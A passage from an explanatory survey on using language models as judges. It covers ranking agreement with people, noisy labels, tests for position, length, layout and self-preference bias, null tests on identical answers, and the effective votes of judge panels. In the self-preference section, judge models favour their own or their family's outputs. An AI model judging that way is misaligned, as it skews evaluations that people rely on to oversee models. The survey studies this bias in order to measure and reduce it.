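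The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human ranking (a Kendall's tau of 0.83). Some reward models with 8 billion parameters did about as well as language models many times larger. The way of asking for a verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Scoring answers one at a time generally gave better rankings than comparing each with an answer from a fixed reference model, except with GPT-4o.

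Labels that agree with human labels less often than chance can still produce a good ranking. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) ranked search systems using 256 human judgments plus automatic labels for the remaining documents. When all the remaining documents were labelled irrelevant, agreement with the human labels was −0.34 (Krippendorff's alpha), but the ranking still had a correlation of 0.70 with the one based on human labels alone. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reporting agreement on individual labels alongside the correlation between rankings.

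Rankings also look more reliable when the systems differ a lot. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, recalculated tau for several popular automatic tests using only pairs of systems with similar scores. They chose gaps typical of the improvements that research papers report:

| Test | Tau for all pairs | Gap between close systems | Tau for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | Under 2 points | 0.196 |
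| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | Under 2 points | 0.207 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | Under 0.5 points | 0.349 |

A tau of 0.196 means that the test orders about 60% of pairs the same way people do, compared with 50% by chance. A one-point gain on such a test is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Part of the drop would occur even with a perfect judge, because the human scores of close systems are also uncertain.

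A judge trained on votes from the people it is meant to imitate can do better. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score before enough users have voted. It uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts that other models have already answered. For each prompt, the reward model scores the new model's answer and another model's answer, and AutoEval converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer. It then combines these probabilities with users' votes on other models to calculate the new model's Arena score.

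Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models released later. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. It also predicted individual preferences 8–10% more accurately than general models such as GPT-5 acting as judges.

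All these figures are Arena's own. A ranking correlation over 40 models can be high even if the method often swaps models that are next to each other in the ranking, although the results for pairs show that this happens mainly when the gap in their scores is small. When two models are within 5 points of each other, Arena's live votes can't separate them either, because their confidence intervals overlap. On Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, a model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51.4% of the votes that pick a winner. Distinguishing this from an even split would take more than 4,600 such votes in direct comparisons. AutoEval predicts which answer users will prefer, which may not be the correct one.

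Judges not trained on Arena votes can produce very different rankings. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five such judges with Arena votes on nine systems. The median kappa for single verdicts was 0.22, and tau for the rankings ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Judges' rankings can also match people's rankings poorly on creative work. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the correlation between the two was typically 0.35 or less.

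### When the human labels are noisy

A judge can disagree with a human label because the label is wrong. If people label 90% of answers correctly, a perfect judge will agree with them only 90% of the time. If a judge is also right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to theirs, they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The agreement rate is then 8 percentage points lower than the judge's accuracy.

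Agreement between two people on the same items helps show how much agreement to expect between a judge and a person. Suppose two labels are equally common, and each person labels a share a of the items correctly, with independent errors. The kappa between a person and the truth is 2a − 1, and the kappa between the two people is (2a − 1)². A perfect judge's kappa with either person would therefore be the square root of the kappa between the two people. A judge only as accurate as one of them would have the same kappa with either person as they have with each other.

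Three recent studies report both kinds of kappa. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people and a judge whether responses broke particular rules. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified what happened to a claim after a user disputed it, and *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) classified whether a model held its position or gave in. The last column of the table applies the square-root formula to their results:

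| Study | Between people | Between judge and people | Expected for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | 0.40 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.63 |

In each study, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The second and third studies attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous categories, which is consistent with the numbers. However, all three judges agreed with people much less than a perfect judge would be expected to, so they probably made many errors. The estimates are rough, particularly for *Beyond Social Pressure*, where only 30 items had labels from two people. A kappa near 0.4 from 30 items could be off by 0.3 or more. If people tend to make the same mistakes, a perfect judge would also score lower than the formula predicts.

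Taking the majority label of several annotators reduces the noise, for the reason given by the jury theorem. If three independent annotators are each right 90% of the time, a perfect judge's kappa would be about 0.94 against their majority label and 0.80 against a single annotator's labels.

A judge's scores can correlate well with people's even when kappa shows that they disagree. For example, a judge that gives every answer one point less than people do has a perfect correlation with them, even though its scores differ from theirs. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tested 54 judges in two steps, on 1,994 items with three human labels each. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, and 27 of those also passed a comparison with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801.

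Adding annotators helps less with open-ended text, where people can disagree without either being wrong. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, people agreed with each other on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons, while GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%. A much better judge than GPT-4 may therefore score little or no higher than 85% on this benchmark.

Votes on Arena vary even more. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve judges assessed 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same answer, the user who had voted agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or the users may have had unusual preferences, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which. A judge can match a ranking based on thousands of votes well while often disagreeing with individual voters, because random differences between voters largely cancel out, though a bias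 that most judges share does not.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the model judge did better where people agreed more. On items where all five agreed, the judge scored 0.93 when it gave yes-or-no verdicts and 0.63 when it used a graded scale.

It is better to validate a judge on all the items, including those on which people disagree, and to report agreement separately for unanimous and divided labels. The judge will also have to grade disputed items, so testing it only on items where people agree would make it look more reliable than it is. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that ambiguous items can have several correct ratings, and that the way a study asks people for ratings affects how well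 its judge appears to do. If the instructions allow more than one reasonable reading, a team can let people mark every rating they would accept and count the judge as wrong only when it gives a rating that they ruled out.

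## Biases of judge models and how to test for them

A judge model is biased when something other than quality shifts its verdicts in a consistent direction. Comparing verdicts with human labels shows how many are wrong, but not why. Most tests for bias change one thing about the answers, such as their order or length, and check whether the verdict changes. Several of these tests need no human labels.

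### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A tester can measure it by having the judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. Suppose a judge does this for 100 pairs and must pick a winner each time. On 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times, on 24 it picks whichever answer comes first, and on 6 whichever comes second. The winner changes on 30 of the 100 pairs, so the flip rate is 30%. The answer shown first wins once in each of the 70 consistent pairs and twice in each of the 24, which makes 70 + 48 = 118 of the 200 verdicts, or 59%.

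Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls a judge's overall lean towards one position "position bias" and its tendency to change its verdict when the answers swap places "position sensitivity". A judge can flip often without favouring either position overall. Ordinary variation between runs also causes flips, but these should favour each position about equally. This judge's flips split 24 to 6 in favour of the first answer. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 700 tests, so the judge does favour the first answer. The team can estimate how many flips come from ordinary variation by running some pairs twice in the same order.

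The bias skews results most when one system's answer always comes first. If systems A and B each win 35 of the 70 consistent pairs and A always comes first, A beats B by 59 to 41. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its experiment, which always showed the reference answer first. Choosing the order at random for each pair removes the advantage from the total on average and requires no extra judge calls, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

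Position bias varied widely among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, and other recent tests found more extreme cases. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a swap test on news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary in second position both times on 794 pairs and the one in first position both times on only one. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, however, GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The direction of the bias may not carry over from one setup to another, so a team has to measure it with its own prompt and material.

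Once the team has both verdicts, it needs a rule for the 30 pairs on which they disagree. Suppose one answer in every pair really is better, and the judge is right on 60 of the 70 consistent pairs. On a pair that flips, one verdict is right and the other wrong, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. A single verdict in random order is therefore right on half of these pairs on average:

| Rule | Judge calls | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
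|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per pair, in random order | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Both orders, and a split is a tie | 200 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Both orders, and a split gives each answer half a win | 200 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Both orders, and a third call in random order settles a split | 230 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

With ties, the remaining verdicts are right 86% of the time instead of 75%, and people can check the undecided pairs. The tie rule suits a team that can leave some pairs undecided, but it works poorly when every pair has a clear winner, because every tie then counts as an error. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, where people also called ties, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points. Three other judges gained between 0.7 and 3.0 points, which could be due to chance. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer can look better on the surface,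 the rule lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points.

Giving each answer half a win has the same effect on individual pairs but lets all 100 pairs count towards a total. Averaging is more useful when the judge gives scores. Suppose it scores A 9 and B 6 when A comes first, and B 7 and A 6 when B comes first. Each answer wins when it comes first, but A averages 7.5 and B 6.5, so A wins overall. This works as long as the advantage of coming first is about the same size in both orders.

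In this example, asking a third time takes more than twice as many calls as asking once but is no more accurate, because the judge's preference for the first position also decides the third verdict. Another call can help if the flips are random, since the judge may then pick the better answer slightly more often than the worse one.

A better prompt can reduce splits. *Judging the Judges* combined swapping with a stronger prompt and found fewer ties than with swapping alone. The combination raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If judging everything twice is too expensive, the team can swap a small sample of pairs with nearly equal answers, where position bias tends to be strongest, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

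### Length and layout

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a judge that usually picks them isn't necessarily biased. A controlled test has the judge compare two versions of an answer that make the same points at different lengths.

Early tests found that weak judges had a strong bias toward longer answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-4. But in 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdicts.

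Part of the change is due to better judges, but the tests also measured different things. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length. If a judge rewards extra explanation and penalises repetition, the two effects can cancel out in a correlation. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested these effects separately in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026). When they added authoritative-sounding clauses with no new information, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version in every pair. When they added obvious filler instead, the longer version did worse. Across 15 judges, the preference for elaborate answers was strong in several cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

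Soumik found that the direction of length bias also varies between judges. On a scale where positive scores mean a preference for longer answers and zero means no preference, Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. When Soumik truncated some answers to make them incomplete, the judges preferred the complete version 88–100% of the time. Telling a judge to favour short answers could make it worse if, like Claude Sonnet 4, it already leans towards them.

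Layout can matter more than length or position. Soumik measured style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of text with headings, bold type and bullet points over plain prose, and position biases of at most 0.04. GPT-4o-mini chose the formatted version in all of Xu, Zeng and colleagues' test pairs. *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, in which rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed GPT-4o's choice 39.4% of the time and changing its length did so 36.6% of the time. These rates don't show which version the judge favours, and some reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

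If a team doesn't want to measure layout, it can use a program to strip the formatting from every answer before the judge sees it. Differences in length are harder to remove without changing the content, so researchers often try to correct for them afterwards.

### Biases that verdicts alone can't reveal

Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that such a correction can depend entirely on an assumption. They start with a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that the judge picks the first answer, a, over the second, b, is

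P = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The coefficient c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers, κ is its bias towards the answer shown first, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability.

Suppose a judge with no position bias prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 73% of the time. The elaborate answer may be one unit better, with no length bias (θ_a − θ_b = 1 and c = 0), or the two may be equally good, with a length bias of one unit (θ_a = θ_b and c = 1). Both explanations give σ(1), or 73%. Comparing more answers can't show which is right, because adding one unit to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting one from c leaves every probability unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the statistical model fitted the data equally well for every value of c, even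 with 26 times as many comparisons.

Swapping the order of two answers tests a judge for position bias, because it changes their position without changing their quality. Since each answer's length stays the same, the swap doesn't test for length bias.

Software can still produce a "corrected" score by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. If elaborate answers really are better, the correction lowers their scores unfairly. In experiments, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It helped on the LLMBar dataset but hurt on SummEval and Nectar.

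The correction can help a lot when the assumption holds. In one test, a judge had to find the five fully correct answers among 30, and the researchers had designed the answers so that elaboration was unrelated to correctness. The correction raised the share that Llama-3.1-8B found from 50% to 82%. It made no difference for the most capable judges, and it lowered the share from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias.

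To replace the assumption with evidence, a team can write the same content at two lengths and include both versions in the comparisons, so that length varies while quality stays fixed. Or it can have people label a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. With ten or more labelled answers, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials, though Xu, Zeng and colleagues say their sample only supports the claim that the error rate is at most 6%.

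### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality warrants. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from other text better than chance. Among models the researchers fine-tuned, those better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

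Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model's own answers may be better than the alternatives. Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions, and its own are better on 80. It picks its own answer on 76 of those 80 questions and on 10 of the other 20. Researchers call the 76 choices legitimate self-preference and the 10 harmful or illegitimate. The judge chose its own answers 86 times in total, only 6 more than it should have, because the 4 better answers it rejected offset 4 of the 10 wrong choices in its own favor.

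Separating the two kinds of self-preference requires a reference label for each question, and earlier experiments that used such labels still reported substantial harmful self-preference, especially in larger models. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that those experiments lacked a control. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it might pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's and asked the judge to compare this new answer with the same alternative. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

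The table shows some of their results on MATH-500 and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The percentages are the average probability that the judge picks the wrong answer, and the middle one follows from the other two:

| Judge | Questions | Number judge got wrong | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 129 | 33% | 38% | −5 |
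| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 20 | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 123 | 43% | 42% | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65% | 42% | +23 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Despite this average, some larger judges, including two in the table, have a real bias. Most of the judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

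One objection to the control is that a judge may find its own wrong answer convincing because the judge repeats the same faulty reasoning, without recognising the text as its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake. The results were similar but less precise.

Open-ended questions have no reference labels to show which answers are wrong, so tests for self-preference can compare judges with people instead. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate quality from bias and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own outputs and to those of other models in their families. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026) reported that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. This figure comes from the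 analysis of twelve judges and 1,460 comparisons mentioned in the previous section. It is relative, so if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, a judge with this bias would choose its own 68% of the time. Comparing judges with people takes account of quality as users see it, but it doesn't show whether a judge favours its own text or a style that it shares with other models.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure self-preference without using human labels or confusing it with real differences in quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in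 both orders. The researchers recorded how often it picked its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between other models' answers.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Models that wrote better answers or were better at recognising large differences in quality were not reliably fairer.

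These figures probably include more than self-preference. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so a gap of 0.25 is too small for them to measure reliably. Yang, Hu and colleagues did check the method against human groupings of 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, and the two agreed on 79.8% of pairs. But subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length and style, although they say it does. Their formula counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. If LongCat favors detailed answers and also writes them, the method counts that preference as self-preference.

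The cause may not matter to a team that only wants a fair ranking, since a judge that favours its own style still gives itself an advantage, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng replaced a few words with synonyms to make authorship harder to recognise, which reduced the bias. Paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse it. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of test, the bias disappeared for two of three judges even without such changes, so there may have been little self-preference to remove.

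Having the judge reason before its verdict gave mixed results in Roytburg and colleagues' tests and increased the bias of some Qwen models. Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced their measure of bias by an average of 31.5% across four models, but more than half of the improvement came from LongCat.

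The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than any candidate. This can fail because a candidate may have been trained on text that the judge or a related model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour such candidates and that this bias is harder to detect than the other biases. However, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. If the team can't avoid a related judge, it can run Roytburg and colleagues' control on questions with known answers.

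### What a judge reports when there is nothing to find

Two identical answers can't differ in quality, so a judge that prefers one of them has made an error, which we can detect without human labels. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

In a test using 102 questions from RewardBench 2, two judges compared an answer with an identical copy of itself and could call a tie. Neither judge ever picked a winner, with either an ordinary prompt or a stricter one. Each judge's true error rate could still be as high as 2.9% (a one-sided 95% limit). A third judge, gpt-oss-120b, picked a winner twice with the ordinary prompt, so its limit is 6.0%.

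A judge that always calls a tie would pass this test perfectly, so the researchers also checked whether each judge could pick the better of two different answers. The judges did this less well with the stricter prompt. Qwen2.5-32B was right in 82% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 59% with the strict one. Out of 204 verdicts per prompt, its ties rose from 1 to 67 while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. The stricter prompt may still be the better choice if a wrong verdict does much more harm than a tie. For Qwen3.6-35B, the stricter prompt increased both ties and wrong choices, so there was no such trade-off.

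Testing a judge on identical answers also can't rule out position bias between different ones. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers. It then judged 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, with each pair shown in both orders. On 58 pairs, it picked the same position both times. Qwen2.5-14B did this on 32 pairs and preferred the same answer in both orders on 27. The two judges had almost the same overall rate of unjustified preferences, so only swapping the order distinguished the effect of position from that of content.

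Errors on unusual inputs should be counted separately. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons between two blank answers. It made no errors on the 40 ordinary pairs, but pooling the two sets would give an error rate of 67%. A program can catch blank answers before they reach the judge.

Two different answers can also serve as a null test if someone can prove they are equivalent. Usami and colleagues wrote pairs of short programs that gave the same output for every input in a limited range, and checked every input by computer. Three judges called a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders. Few kinds of text allow such a proof, and the programs were simple, so this result doesn't show how a judge would treat two equally good essays.

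### A ready-made test suite

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free, open-source software that builds tests for a team's own judge, prompt and rubric. Its authors work at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. The software uses a language model to write altered versions of graded responses. Another model can check the alterations, and people can accept, edit or reject them before the judge sees them.

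Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting a good response so that it breaks the rubric, while others should not, such as adding blank lines or indentation, paraphrasing the text, or changing its length but not its facts. The software can also repeat identical inputs, write responses that deserve each score on a scale, and edit records of an AI agent's actions so that they break or satisfy a rule.

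Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. The judges did worse at scoring student essays from 1 to 6 than at answering yes-or-no questions about safety. Part of the gap arises because the test counts a score of 4 instead of 5 as a complete failure. GPT-4o's essay scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the intended scores and differed from them by an average of only 0.23 points.

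Three of the benchmarks included layout changes that kept the wording the same, and on two of them the judges had their lowest average scores on these changes. The evidence is weak because most tests used only ten items. In the test with agents, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of 16 records that broke a rule, while the other three judges each recognised 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The software also compares each verdict with the intended label rather than with the judge's verdict on the original, so a judge that grades a response wrongly both before and after a layout change loses points even though the layout had no effect.

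A team should set aside time to check the generated tests. People had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records that were supposed to break a rule, partly because the model that wrote them had safety restrictions. The listed tests cover single responses, so a team that compares pairs needs to add a swap test, and a self-preference test if the judge is related to a candidate. Good results on ordinary answers also don't show that a judge would resist text written to sway it.

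## Adding a second judge or a panel

A team that doubts a single judge model can use several and combine their verdicts, usually by majority vote for labels and by the average or median for scores. If judges from different companies make different mistakes, the others will usually outvote the one that is wrong. *GPBam* (2026), a test of German public law, uses three open models from three developers to grade each essay for this reason. It takes the median of their scores to limit the effect of one unusually strict or lenient judge.

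Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, argued that three small judges could replace one large one. GPT-4 was then the usual choice. They compared it with a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 on three sets of factual questions, with the correct answers in the prompt, and on ranking chatbots. The table shows agreement with people (kappa) on the questions and with Arena's ranking (tau) on the chatbots:

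| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel did better than GPT-4 on every test, and GPT-4 cost seven to eight times as much. The panel's errors were also more even across the systems it graded, which matters when ranking them. On one set of questions, the gap between its scores and people's had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across systems, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

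These models are now obsolete. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's advantage over its own best member was much smaller than its advantage over GPT-4, and on HotpotQA Claude 3 Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

### The effective number of votes

A panel is worth fewer votes than it has members if the members tend to be wrong on the same items. To see how many fewer, record each judge's error on an item as 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these errors have the same variance, v, for every judge, and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The sum of k judges' errors then has a variance made up of k terms of v, one for each judge, and k(k − 1) terms that average ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the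 variance of the panel's average error:

v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For m independent judges, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel of k judges is worth k independent votes if the judges' errors are unrelated, but only one if they always make the same errors. Nine judges whose errors have a mean correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation cannot raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

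A correlation of 0.391 may not sound high. But if two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, it means that both are wrong on about 17% of them, compared with 9% for independent judges. The table shows how quickly the benefit of adding judges shrinks, even at half that correlation:

| Judges | Effective votes, ρ = 0.391 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
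| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 |

The formula comes from survey statistics and describes how much an average varies. It doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how good the judges are.

### Nine judges and 100 human labels per item

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the most common label. Kohli also included 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, which have fixed labels.

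For comparison, Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, but independently. The simulation sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed, and estimated how often each judge confused one label with another at each level. It then drew the nine votes separately and counted the majority, 10,000 times per item. The last four columns of the table show the percentage of verdicts that were right:

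| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Votes weighted by accuracy | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels that measured its accuracy, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy, but luck is unlikely to explain its 6.5-point lead over the panel on SNLI.

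The simulated figures are probably too high to use as a target, because items within each level of difficulty still vary and real judges will tend to fail together on the harder ones. Sorting the MNLI items into ten levels instead of three raised the share of the shortfall that difficulty explained, but only from 6.8% to 13.5%.

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, all nine were right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one. When the nine real judges gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with almost 100% in the simulation. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge disagreed.

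Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli then tried to improve accuracy by combining the same verdicts differently. Giving more accurate judges more weight made almost no difference, even though the weights came from human labels. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without using labels, raised accuracy by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lowered it by 1.3 on MNLI. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated judges on any dataset. Weights that also accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on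 RewardBench but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Reweighting can't help on an item that every judge gets wrong, because no judge voted for the right answer.

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes on MNLI. Having the judges reason first reduced this to 1.94, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

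### Judges from different companies

Teams often choose judges from different companies so that they are less likely to make the same errors. In Kohli's data this helped only slightly. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within the two families that had two members. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.603.

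Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise this figure even for unrelated models. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made each model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models improve. A panel of the strongest judges may therefore make similar mistakes even if the judges come from different companies.

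Shared errors also favour some of the models being judged. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge.

Newer judges have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on samples from the same three datasets. By the formula above, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges were. The count is higher if the measure considers which labels the judges chose, not only whether they were right. The judges' votes matched the division of labels among 100 people about as closely as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would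 have. Li, Yu and Li caution that this isn't a general rate for replacing people with judges.

A second judge may repeat the first judge's errors even if it works differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took its 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of ratings and compared them with the verdicts of three ordinary judges. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% gave the same wrong rating as Jev, whereas 50.3% would be expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible.

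### Confirming a result with a second judge

A team without human labels may repeat a comparison using a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges pick the same winner. Han and Kim tested this check in their study of Arena votes. They registered their hypotheses, prompt and analysis before collecting the main results, so they couldn't choose any of these to fit the data.

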